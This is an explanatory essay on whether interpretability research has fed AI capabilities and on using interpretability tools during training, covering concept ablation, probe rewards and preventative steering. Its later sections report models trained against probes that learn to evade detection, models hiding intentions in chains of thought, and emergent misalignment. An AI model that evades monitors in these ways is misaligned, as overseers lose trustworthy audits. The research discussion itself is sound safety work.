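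| Model | Induction task | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| S4D, a state space model | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| H3, the new design | 100.0% | 99.8% |

The team concluded that the older state space models lacked the ability to remember what came after a particular token and the ability to compare tokens across the text. H3 has parts for both. Its first state space model shifts its contents by one place at each step, so it keeps a short log of recent tokens. H3 multiplies this log by the current value, so a value gets through only if the right key came just before it. A second state space model stores the value for the rest of the text. H3 then multiplies the stored value by the current query, which releases it when the key comes up again. The log does much the same job as the earlier of the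 two heads in Olsson's account.

The results carried over to real text. The usual measure is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. With 125 million parameters, H3 reached a perplexity of 21.0 on a collection of web pages, compared with 24.0 for Gated State Spaces and 20.6 for a transformer. A hybrid that kept two attention layers and used H3 for the rest reached 19.6. At 1.3 billion parameters, the hybrid also generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer.

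"Hungry Hungry Hippos" clearly credits the finding, but it also traces associative recall to a 2016 paper, which predates the discovery of induction heads, and says that linear attention, a variant of attention that needs less compute, loosely inspired the H3 layer. A hybrid of Gated State Spaces with two attention layers reached a perplexity of 19.8, only 0.2 worse than the H3 hybrid. Adding some ordinary attention therefore made up for nearly all the weaknesses that H3 had fixed. Interpretability helped a lot with the attention-free version, though tinkering would probably have produced something similar within a year or two. It contributed little to the hybrid, the version that beat transformers.

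### Hyena and the later history of these designs

In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) added counting, arithmetic and other tasks to the recall and induction tests, and made the tests harder with longer sequences and larger vocabularies. They used the results to choose between designs for Hyena, which replaces attention with long filters over the text and repeated multiplication. On associative recall over 131,000 tokens, Hyena scored 97.2% and H3 scored 0.6%. Designs that did better on the small tests also did better on ordinary text, so a designer could compare many ideas without training a full language model for each.

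At about 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity with 20% less training computation. The saving came from no longer comparing every pair of tokens, a goal many engineers already had. The interpretability tests helped Hyena keep its quality without those comparisons. Poli and colleagues cite Olsson's work and several other interpretability papers as the basis for their tests.

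Neither H3 nor Hyena replaced the transformer. *Zoology* (2023), a follow-up study, found that designs like Hyena still recalled earlier text less well than attention did. But later models built on both. Tri Dao, one of H3's two lead designers, later created Mamba with Albert Gu. Mamba simplifies the H3 block and lets the input control what the running summary keeps. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 language models combine Mamba layers with a few attention layers. Hyena's descendants have done well in biology, where Evo 2 uses one to process DNA sequences of up to a million bases.

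Some safety researchers worried about H3 at the time. A 2023 forum post, *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, called it a real example of a danger that had seemed mostly theoretical, though its author doubted that this type of architecture would become the state of the art. One commenter replied that no capability advance credited to interpretability had lasted as models grew. That claim now looks too strong, since some large models use relatives of H3. It is much less clear how much of their success came from research on induction heads, because Mamba's main improvement over H3 was a new idea and hybrid models worked without H3.

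### Attention sinks and StreamingLLM

An attention sink is a token that gets a lot of attention without carrying much meaning. It is usually the first token of the text.

Attention sinks became widely known through a practical problem. A chatbot stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them, and in a long conversation they fill up the memory. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) showed in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* that keeping only the most recent ones, the obvious remedy, ruins the model's predictions as soon as the first tokens drop out. Llama-2-13B, an open-weight model, had a perplexity of 5,158 with the latest 1,024 tokens in memory, but 5.40 with the first four tokens and the latest 1,020.

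The team plotted attention in a smaller Llama model and found that, beyond the first two layers, the heads put most of their weight on the first token. To check whether that token's meaning mattered, they replaced the first four tokens with line breaks. Perplexity was still only 5.60, so the tokens' position mattered rather than their meaning.

One explanation is that softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, so the head must put weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. Every later token can attend to the first token, which makes it a convenient place for unneeded weight. Deleting the first token removes a large term from the softmax denominator, and the weights of all the other tokens rise sharply.

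StreamingLLM, the resulting method, keeps the first four tokens along with the recent ones. It needs no retraining, stayed stable over 4 million tokens, and ran up to 22.2 times as fast as the best working alternative, which recomputed the recent text for each new token. It still discards everything between the first four tokens and the recent ones, so it doesn't extend the model's memory.

Engineers would probably have found this within months by tinkering. One who tried keeping different sets of tokens could have come across it without looking at attention. Xiao and colleagues also mention two similar observations from the same year. Bondarenko and colleagues, who worked on compressing models, had seen attention heads produce extreme numbers, and Evan Miller had proposed changing softmax to prevent this.

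### Register tokens

In 2023, Timothée Darcet and colleagues found a related pattern in vision transformers, which divide an image into small patches and treat each patch as a token. The tokens for a few patches in plain parts of the background had extremely large activations. The models were apparently using these tokens to store information about the whole image instead of about their own patches.

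The team added a few extra tokens, called registers, that didn't correspond to any part of the image. The strange patches disappeared, the attention maps became much cleaner, and the models did somewhat better at tasks such as marking out objects. Meta's DINOv3, a 2025 vision model, has four registers.

This is one of the stronger examples of interpretability leading to better models, because the team found a fault by looking inside the models and designed a remedy for it. People who only wanted higher scores might have added spare tokens anyway, since vision transformers already had one token that didn't correspond to an image patch. But ordinary accuracy scores barely showed the fault, so they would have had less reason to try, and it might have taken them a few years.

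### From keeping sinks to replacing them

StreamingLLM works around the sinks in models that are already trained. Xiao and colleagues also trained small models with a dedicated sink token at the start of every text. With this one token kept in memory, the model did as well as an ordinary model that kept four initial tokens. Miller's simpler change to softmax adds 1 to the denominator, so the weights can add up to less than 1 and a head can attend to almost nothing.

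OpenAI's gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models from 2025, uses a version of this in which each head learns its own number instead of the fixed 1. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) cites Miller and StreamingLLM. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash also has a learned sink, according to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies.

The benefit varies between models. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a test of the gpt-oss method in which some heads used the learned sink while others kept using the first token. Perplexity didn't clearly improve, so MiniMax, a Chinese developer, didn't adopt the method. The method may also be incomplete, because the learned sink takes up attention weight but adds nothing to the head's output. An ordinary sink token also adds a nearly constant amount that the model can use, and *Attention Sinks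 and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) suggests that gpt-oss still relies on very large activations at the first token to provide this amount.

### Gated attention

The largest measured gain comes from the Qwen team at Alibaba. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added a gate to each attention head, which multiplies the head's output by numbers between 0 and 1:

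*Y′* = *Y* ⊙ σ(*XW*)

*Y* is the head's output, *X* is the current token's activations, *W* is a learned matrix, σ maps each number to the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. When a head has no useful information to add, the gate can now reduce its output to nearly zero, so a sink is no longer necessary.

The team compared more than 30 variants on models with 15 billion or 1.7 billion parameters. In the larger model, the best gate lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761 and raised the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58.8 to 60.8. This gate added about 200 million parameters. An alternative that added 400 million elsewhere lowered perplexity only to 5.964, while a simpler gate that added 1.6 million lowered it to 5.792, so the extra parameters don't fully explain the improvement. The smaller gated models also trained stably at settings where ordinary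 ones failed.

Sinks almost vanished, with the share of attention on the first token falling from 46.7% to 4.8%. It would be natural to conclude that the models improved because the sinks had gone, but the team's other variants count against this:

| Gate | Attention on the first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| On the output, never less than half open | 45.1% | 5.900 |
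| On the values | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| On the output, separate for each head | 4.8% | 5.761 |

The gate that never closed more than halfway produced nearly half of the improvement, even though it left the attention sink almost intact. The shared gate produced about 85% of the improvement with 30% of attention still on the first token. Qiu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the gate making the head's computation less restricted and filtering out irrelevant information.

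Removing sinks may matter more for long texts. After the team extended both models to handle 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on a test of long-text skills, while the ordinary model scored 31.7. The team suspects that the ordinary model's sinks adapted badly to the extension, but says it has no rigorous explanation.

The team found the gate mostly by tinkering. Gates were already common in other kinds of network, and the team had noticed that an earlier design kept most of its gains when they removed everything except its gate. They then tried many gate positions and types, and afterwards used attention sinks to help explain the results. The test has an unusually clear answer in this case, because tinkering did find the gain.

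However, interpretability research had already led to a gate two years earlier. In 2023, Bondarenko and colleagues found that some heads were, in effect, learning to do nothing, and they added a gate to make this easier. They wanted to remove extreme activations so that models could run on less precise numbers, which need less computing power. Qiu and colleagues call this the closest work to their own. The two teams arrived at the gate in different ways, but only the Qwen team showed what it could do for large language models.

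*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows that a learned sink also acts as a gate, because a sink with weight *a* multiplies the head's normal output by 1 − *a*. The paper uses this result to design a training method meant to stop a model from relying on just a few of its heads.

### Which current models have changed their attention

According to Su and colleagues, Alibaba uses gated attention in the production models Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5. Many others still have attention sinks. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) finds them in Gemma and Llama models, and finds that Qwen3.6 moves in and out of sink-like states from layer to layer.

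The science of attention sinks is still unsettled. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in that model to three interacting parts, and disrupting any of them weakens, moves or removes it. It concludes that there is no single mechanism, because sinks also appear in models with different architectures, and that a fix for one architecture may fail in another. This could be one reason a learned sink worked for OpenAI but not for MiniMax.

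Miller's formula and Bondarenko's gate, two remedies for sinks, both date from 2023, before most of the detailed explanations. A rough idea of what was going wrong was therefore enough to design a remedy. Su and colleagues make the remedies look like products of the explanations, because they describe the research as a sequence in which people first used sinks, then explained them from 2024 and began to remove them systematically from 2025.

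Work on induction heads has sometimes lagged behind practice too. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) shows that, in the simplified setting it studies, induction heads take longer to form when the training texts are longer. This suggests starting with short texts, which developers already tend to do because it costs less. The Qwen team, for instance, trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens before moving to 32,000.

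### Are scaling laws a form of understanding?

The scaling law in DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper predicts a model's loss with the formula

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the researchers fitted the other numbers to the results of over 400 training runs. *E* is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. The formula implied that developers had been making models too big and training them on too little text. DeepMind then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on about four times as much text as its earlier 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher. Chinchilla did better for the same amount of computation.

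*The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* counts this scaling law as an insight into how language models work, with some justification. The law predicts the results of training runs that nobody has tried, and it corrected an expensive mistake. But the formula would be the same whatever the network computed inside. Olsson and colleagues treat scaling laws and the study of a model's internals as separate subjects, but think they might be connected because the formation of induction heads appears as a small bump in the overall loss.

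Scaling laws are measurement rather than interpretability under any definition of interpretability that requires looking inside the model. Tinkering would also have found the gains from them, since fitting a curve to hundreds of training runs is a systematic form of tinkering.

### Potts's broad definition

Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, defends a much wider view of the field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), an essay he wrote for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised. He argues that all major innovations in AI come from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave. He counts this analysis as interpretability even when it is informal and mixed with intuition and trial and error.

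His examples include H3, register tokens, the study of attention sinks, and better ways of representing each token's position in a transformer, which helped make very long inputs possible. His oldest example is from 2013, when Zeiler and Fergus visualized what the layers of an image classifier responded to. They saw that the first layer missed some kinds of detail, gave that layer smaller filters that moved across the image in smaller steps, and got a more accurate classifier. Few later cases go so directly from finding a fault to fixing it. Even so, researchers would soon have found this improvement by trial and error, because by 2014 others were getting excellent results with even smaller filters.

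How strong the record looks depends on how much counts as interpretability:

| Case | Explains a mechanism | Looks inside the model | Analyses how models behave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and H3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| StreamingLLM | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Register tokens | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Gated attention at Qwen | No | Mainly afterwards | Yes |
| Chinchilla scaling law | No | No | Yes |

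Under the strictest definition, the list is short and H3 is the main entry. This fits Dan Hendrycks's claim that interpretability has had almost no capability externalities. Under Potts's definition, interpretability has contributed to nearly every advance in the field. But a definition this broad includes much of ordinary machine learning research, so it doesn't help a safety researcher judge whether a particular study of a model's internals is likely to advance capabilities. The middle column is the most useful for this, and it contains several real but mostly modest gains.

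Potts is much less positive about safety. He hopes interpretability will eventually help, but writes that he has no success story to cite. In 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely flattering towards users. People noticed this from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to look inside the model. A commenter on the H3 post had made a similar point two years earlier, saying that interpretability had led to as few lasting improvements in alignment as in capabilities, and that far more papers used it for capabilities. The weak record on capabilities is therefore not very reassuring if the record on safety is just as weak.

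### What published cases leave out

These cases come from looking for successes, and the number of failed attempts is unknown, so they can't show how often interpretability leads to a better model. MiniMax's account of the learned sink is unusual because it records an idea that didn't help. Most teams drop such ideas without writing about them, which makes interpretability look more productive than it is.

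Commercial secrecy has the opposite effect. The frontier labs publish little about the design of their strongest models, so outsiders can't check whether those models use gates, learned sinks or something better from the labs' own unpublished research. Open-weight models are easier to inspect, which is partly why most of the public evidence comes from them. Nobody outside the labs knows which of these two distortions is larger.

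Citations are also an imperfect guide. A team may cite an interpretability paper because it gave them the idea, because it helped explain a result they already had, or because reviewers expect the citation. The gpt-oss model card's references show that OpenAI knew about earlier work on attention sinks, but not whether that work prompted the design or how much the design helped. An engineer may also use an idea from a paper or conversation without citing it.

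A better estimate would need a list of interpretability findings, made before knowing which would be useful, and a record of every attempt to use them. A large lab could compile both from its experiment logs, but none has published them.

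## Experiments that use interpretability tools during training

Researchers have begun to use interpretability tools during training to influence what a model learns from its data. Most of these experiments involve fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples.

### Splitting a training step into labelled features

Goodfire published its version in February 2026 and calls it intentional design. It starts from the problem that every example teaches a model several things at once. In Goodfire's example, a model is trained on maths solutions written in pirate slang. An ordinary training step pushes the model towards the arithmetic and the slang, but also towards an encouraging tone and sentences that begin with "So", and the trainer can only accept or reject the whole step.

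Intentional design would let the trainer choose:

1. The program runs the text through the model and computes the gradient as usual, including how the loss would change with the activations at each token.
2. A sparse autoencoder supplies a list of features with labels such as "pirate speech".
3. The program scores each feature by how much the step involves it.
4. A person, or a language model with written instructions, reads the labels of the high-scoring features and decides which to keep.
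5. A training algorithm updates the weights without the rejected part.

The score for feature *i* is

average over tokens of *zᵢ* (*dᵢ · g*)

where *zᵢ* is how active the feature is at a token, *dᵢ* is the feature's direction and *g* is the gradient for the activations there. A feature scores highly if the text activates it and the gradient points along it.

The obvious way to carry out the last step is to delete the pirate direction from the gradient. If *v* is that direction, with length 1, the trainer would replace *g* with

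*g′* = *g* − (*g · v*)*v*

Goodfire says this fails. The training text is still full of pirate words, so the loss still falls whenever the model gets better at predicting them. Blocking one direction leaves thousands of others, and over many steps the model learns a new way to represent pirate speech. The company's motto is "not fighting backprop" (backprop is the procedure that computes the gradient), so it looks for methods where learning the slang no longer lowers the loss.

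The essay doesn't specify the algorithm for the last step or give measurements for the pirate example. It also acknowledges that a developer could solve this case more simply by writing the same solutions in plain English and training the model to prefer them. Intentional design would be more useful where nobody has the extra data or nobody has noticed what else the examples teach.

### Using a probe as the reward

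Goodfire offers its hallucination experiment as an early example of what the approach can do. Prasad and colleagues ran it on Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model. Checking a long answer for invented facts is slow because each claim has to be looked up, so the team tried to have most of the checking done by probes. The team trained the probes much as Obeso and colleagues had, using labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search. The reinforcement learning worked like this:

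1. One probe locates each factual claim in Gemma's answer, and a second estimates the probability that Gemma invented it.
2. If the probability is high, a separate prompt asks Gemma to keep the claim, withdraw it or correct it.
3. A frozen copy of the original Gemma processes the reply, and further probes on the copy's activations estimate whether the reply dealt with the error.
4. The program multiplies this estimate by scores for readability and staying on topic. The result is the reward, and training updates Gemma's weights but not the copy's.

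The frozen copy is the main safeguard against a model that learns to pass the probes' checks while still making things up. Only the text the model writes affects the reward, so it gains nothing by changing its own activations. It could still learn wordings that the probes misclassify, but people can read those.

The full system, which generated 32 replies for each suspect claim and used the probes to pick the best, reduced hallucinations by 58%. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from Gemma inventing less by itself, so someone who downloaded only the new weights would get a small part of the benefit. Another 13 points came from the corrections themselves, and 35 came from Gemma inventing less in the rest of the answer once a correction had appeared. Without inserting corrections into the running answer, the reduction was 31%. The original Gemma, with no reinforcement learning, did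 about as well as that when it had the same probes and inserted its own corrections.

The probes caught 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. Gemma corrected 22% of those and withdrew 36%, but mishandled the remaining 42%.

General ability changed little:

| Test | Original Gemma | After training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 69.2 | 67.2 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 72.3 | 73.0 |
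| MATH (competition maths) | 23.3 | 23.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 26.3 | 27.3 |

These scores could hide a loss in maths. Google reports 83.8 on MATH for the same original model, so the team's test set-up missed most of Gemma's maths ability. The team did rule out the possibility that the model hallucinated less only because it said less. It made 63.4 checkable claims per answer after training, compared with 63.6 before. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so any consistent mistake it makes would affect both, although the team also checked samples by hand.

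Computing rewards with the probes for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while the team estimates that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. The probes also detected information that Gemma couldn't express in words. Picking the best of 256 corrections by Gemma's own written grades did nearly 15 percentage points worse than using the probes to pick from the same corrections. A developer could use the same method for other qualities that are expensive to check, whether or not they relate to safety.

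### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning removes a concept from a model's activations during training. Casademunt and colleagues introduced it in 2025 and tested it on emergent misalignment, among other problems. Earlier that year, Betley and colleagues had found that models fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked unrelated questions. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

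The trainer first finds directions that represent the unwanted concept and collects them in a matrix *V*, whose columns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Every time the model processes a training example, the program replaces the activations *h* with

*h′* = *h* − *VVᵀh*

This deletes the part of *h* that lies along those directions, so the model has to learn the task without them. The trainer stops the deletion when training ends.

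Neel Nanda (2026), who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and worked on the method, explains in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* why this can work when deleting a direction from the gradient often doesn't. Training tends to find the easiest way to fit the data. If a model can fit the data only by getting round the intervention, the intervention has to be very robust. But a model can learn to write insecure code without becoming malicious in general, so the intervention only has to make becoming malicious harder than learning just to write insecure code. The pirate example is less favourable, because a model can't predict pirate text well without learning to produce pirate slang.

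*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that the method reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in two open-weight models, with 24 billion and 32 billion parameters. It also gave a better trade-off between misalignment and performance than the alternatives. But it needs a sparse autoencoder for each model and people to interpret the features, and nobody had yet shown that it works across a wider range of models.

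Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, independently tested a similar intervention on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf ran the model on the same answers twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once as cautious, and identified the main directions in which its activations differed. Because the answers were identical, the differences came from how the model represented the speaker. Nadaf then removed those directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to zero, while removing random directions instead left it at 27.5%.

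The model also failed to learn the task, and its score for reproducing the bad advice fell from 0.90 to zero. This is unsurprising because giving reckless advice in one field is already a form of the trait that Nadaf had removed. The result shows that the intervention is powerful, but it can't show that a trainer can remove a bad trait and keep a useful skill learned from the same examples.

Nadaf also removed the same directions from the gradient for the weights. Misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the intervention. This fits Goodfire's warning, although the comparison is inexact because the two experiments trained different parts of the model.

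Finding the right directions can be hard as well. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) took a direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a second model, built on the same base but trained on bad medical advice. Misalignment went up, whereas removing the medical model's own direction reduced it. Removing a direction that helps with one dataset may therefore do harm with another, so developers can't simply keep a standard list of directions to remove.

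### Preventative steering

Preventative steering aims to stop a model from picking up a bad trait by adding that trait to its activations during fine-tuning. It uses persona vectors, the directions in a model's activations that Chen, Arditi and colleagues identified in 2025 for traits such as flattery, malice and a tendency to hallucinate. Because the vector already supplies the trait during training, changing the weights to produce it would do little to lower the loss. The trainer removes the vector after training, ideally leaving a model that doesn't show the trait.

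Subtracting the vector during training can backfire. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which this raised misalignment from 24% to 51%, apparently because the model learned to compensate for the subtraction. They ran the experiment only once, on one 7-billion-parameter model.

Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, applied the method to an ordinary task, which was teaching a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model 1,000 facts from after its training data ended. To the model, a new true fact looks much like an invented one, so it may conclude that it should state things it isn't sure about. The aim was to add the facts without adding hallucinations. Both steering methods below brought hallucination back to its original level:

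| Method | Correct answers about the new facts |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | about 6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93% |
| Fine-tuning, then subtracting the vector in use | 37% |
| Preventative steering during fine-tuning | 79% |

Preventative steering largely preserved MMLU scores, while subtracting the vector after training reduced them substantially. So preventative steering kept most, but not all, of the new knowledge. Chen and Arditi also tried it on harmless medical data, where it hardly changed MMLU scores.

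MMLU measures only part of what can go wrong. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, repeated the approach on three models and also tested how often they complied with harmful requests. They trained the models on data meant to induce hallucination, then compared no steering with the strongest setting:

| Model | Hallucination trait at the strongest setting | Successful harmful requests, no steering | Successful harmful requests, strongest setting |
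|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Steering changed refusals far more than the trait it was aimed at. The side effect was welcome here, and part of it may have been the restoration of refusals that fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have weakened. Steering against flattery had smaller and less predictable effects. In the Llama model, it raised the success rate of harmful requests from 8.2% to 11.9%, while results on another safety test improved. MMLU scores never changed by more than about two points within a run of settings, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed these effects.

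The two teams disagree about how well the method suppresses its target. Chen and Arditi steered every layer, while Tang and colleagues steered only one, which may explain much of the difference. The teams also used different training data, and Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once.

Developers can apply the same idea without looking inside a model. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to the training examples, then leave it out when people use the model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites a test in which this method cut emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%, but warns that the behaviour may remain latent. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that inoculation prompting is already used in frontier deployments. It is much easier to adopt than a method that changes activations,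 so interpretability tools have to work noticeably better to justify the extra effort.

### A test on ordinary training data

Most of these experiments use data built to produce a bad trait. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), a later Goodfire paper, instead studies Dolci, a public dataset that developers use to train real models. Part of Dolci consists of pairs of answers, one marked as better, and training on these pairs makes a model more likely to write answers like the better ones.

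The team used a sparse autoencoder to find features that were more common in the preferred answers, and predicted from these how training would change the model. The predictions explained about 90% of the variation in the actual changes for broad features, and 58% for behaviours tied to particular kinds of question. The team also found faults in the dataset that its makers presumably didn't intend. Some examples rewarded complying with unsafe requests, and others rewarded flattering users about their physics theories or adding web links, nearly all of them invented, to answers on sensitive subjects. Models trained on the data did become less likely to refuse harmful requests.

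To change what a model learned, the team tried removing data, steering during training, inoculation prompts and reward shaping. Reward shaping replaces the normal reward *r* with

*r′* = *r* − λ*s*

where *s* measures how strongly an answer shows the unwanted concept and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Reversing the sign encourages a concept instead. On four models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, this was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. The models kept much of the accuracy they had gained from the data.

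Other targets were harder to isolate. When the team tried to reduce only bold text, the models often used fewer emojis and tables too. Using autoencoder features separated these habits better but reduced each one less. The team also targeted four narrow faults, including flattery about physics and invented links, but even the best method gave a statistically reliable reduction only in invented links. Encouraging a playful style worked well, but the models' general ability fell roughly in proportion to how strongly the team encouraged it.

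The choosing step in Goodfire's pirate example is therefore harder on real data than the neat labels make it look, because many concepts overlap. Predicting what a model will learn from a dataset seems closer to practical use. It needs no change to the training method, and a developer could use it to remove unsafe examples or to find data that makes a model better at its job.

### Models built to be understood

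All the methods so far start from an ordinary model and try to influence it. OpenAI instead tried to train models that are easier to understand from the beginning. In an ordinary transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron interacts with thousands of others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) kept only the largest weights in each matrix after each training step and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

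They trained these small models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network that could still do it, which researchers call a circuit. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One circuit, which has nine connections, closes quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. An early layer has one neuron that detects any opening quotation mark and another whose activation is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where the model predicts a matching mark.

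Researchers can use this kind of understanding to predict failures. Another circuit tracks nested lists by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text so far. The team predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. For a fixed number of weights, making a model sparser makes it worse at predicting text, though a larger model can be both sparser and better at prediction. The team thinks sparse models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities. It hopes to build ones as capable as GPT-3 and look for the same mechanisms in more capable models.

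*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) has since found that people can interpret many of the remaining weights one at a time, far more often than in ordinary models. Weight sparsity still makes a model less competitive, so a company is unlikely to sell a sparse model. It is the field's clearest example of a tradeoff between safety-relevant understanding and competitiveness. But what researchers learn from a sparse model may help them improve an ordinary one.

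### Whether training spoils the test

The brain scan that Amodei hopes for would be a held-out test only if developers hadn't used the same tool in training. Otherwise a clean result could mean either that the model has no tendency to deceive people or seek power, or just that the tool no longer detects the tendency. Some safety researchers call training on interpretability "the most forbidden technique", and several have criticised Goodfire for working on it.

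One critic, replying to Nanda's essay, argues that a developer who trains on a model's activations has no deeper level left to check. A developer who trains on the model's answers can still check its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and one who also trains on the chain of thought can still check the activations. But if training on activations makes the warning signs disappear, the model may just have learned to represent the same thing differently.

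In some experiments so far, models trained against a detector behaved better, while in others they mainly learned to avoid detection. The outcome seems to depend on the quality of the detector, the training method and how far the model can drift from its starting point. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found both outcomes in small open-weight models. Models trained against fixed probes soon learned to satisfy them while still complying with harmful requests. When the team kept updating the probes, the models became less harmful and more honest, with little loss of general ability, and new probes could still detect harmful and dishonest content almost as well as before.

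That is encouraging, but the models trained to be less harmful rarely refused openly. Instead, they often changed the subject or produced garbled text, which is worse than refusing. The honesty training didn't have this problem.

Goodfire also reports that its hallucination probes kept working. When Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on the trained model instead of the frozen copy, the probes picked equally good corrections. They think more training might change this. But Bhalla and colleagues found that after they used a refusal direction in training, steering the model by adding that direction had less effect than before. Recomputing the direction from the trained model helped, but didn't fully restore the effect. None of these experiments tested whether a model could hide a plan to deceive its developers.

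### Nanda's case and the burden of proof

Nanda thinks researchers should study these methods, though he doesn't know whether using them on frontier models would be good overall. He argues that some goals are easier to specify with a model's internals than with its behaviour. For example, a developer may want a model to do the right thing for the right reason, and not just because it has noticed it is being tested. Two models with different reasons can give identical answers, and a reward based only on answers would then be the same for both.

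He also thinks critics hold training on a model's internals to an unusually strict standard. All training pushes a model to score well on an imperfect measure of what people want. Developers accept this when they train on a model's answers, and he sees no reason in principle why training on its activations must be different. Researchers can test whether it is by experiment.

Nanda doubts that the held-out test is yet as valuable as its defenders assume. He doesn't trust any existing lie detector, and he considers the interpretability checks in Anthropic's published model reports experimental. Interpretability also includes many tools, so if training stops a simple probe from working, a more complex one might still work.

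Regularly retraining a probe during training seems riskier to Nanda than keeping it fixed, because the model is then under constant pressure to become hard to probe. The 2026 study of updated probes found no such damage, but he is concerned about what happens if the pressure continues for long enough. He worries less about purely commercial uses, such as making a model write tidier code, because he guesses that they would do less harm to tools for detecting deception. If he is right, the uses that help capabilities most directly may be the least dangerous to safety audits.

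The critic's reply is mainly about how labs will behave. The critic thinks labs use a profitable technique unless someone shows that it hides bad behaviour, but that they should have to show first that it doesn't. The critic's example is training on chains of thought, which Anthropic did at first, by this account, and OpenAI had to write a whole paper to show that it can teach models to hide their intentions. If a method appeared to stop models from cheating on their tasks, a lab would probably use it even without a detector that it knew the method didn't affect.

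Nanda answers that outsiders can check for hidden behaviour fairly easily, and that he would probably assign a junior researcher to do it. He adds that showing damage to a tool wouldn't be enough to stop a lab, because someone would also have to show that the tool mattered. People could easily make that case for chains of thought, which anyone can read.

Both positions allow for more experiments. They disagree about what should happen while the results are uncertain, and on that question the critic has the stronger argument. Outside researchers can test a published method on an open-weight model, but they can't inspect a frontier model whose developer keeps the training private. If the method damages monitoring only at large scale, the developer may be the only one able to notice, and it would have to look for damage in a product that seems to be working well.

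### Training with some tools and testing with others

Goodfire proposes using some interpretability tools in training and reserving others for testing. Training processes enormous amounts of text, so it needs tools that take little compute, such as sparse autoencoders. Developers test a finished model far less often, so they can use slower methods, such as activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and AI agents that investigate a model at length. These slower methods might remain a fair test if developers never use them in training.

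This works only if the two groups fail in different ways. Goodfire recognises that its most successful tools all share an assumption about how models represent concepts, so a model that learned to break the assumption could evade several of them at once. The company is more optimistic about activation oracles because they can express much more complicated relationships. It describes all such solutions as hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them in a frontier training run.

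A developer would also have to avoid using the test results to guide training. Suppose a test finds signs of deception, and the developer keeps changing the training and retesting until the tenth attempt shows none. The developer has then selected a model that passes the test, even though the test was never used to compute a gradient. This selection pressure is much weaker than training directly against the test, but it grows with every attempt. A separate team could reduce it by keeping some tests secret from the people who train the model.

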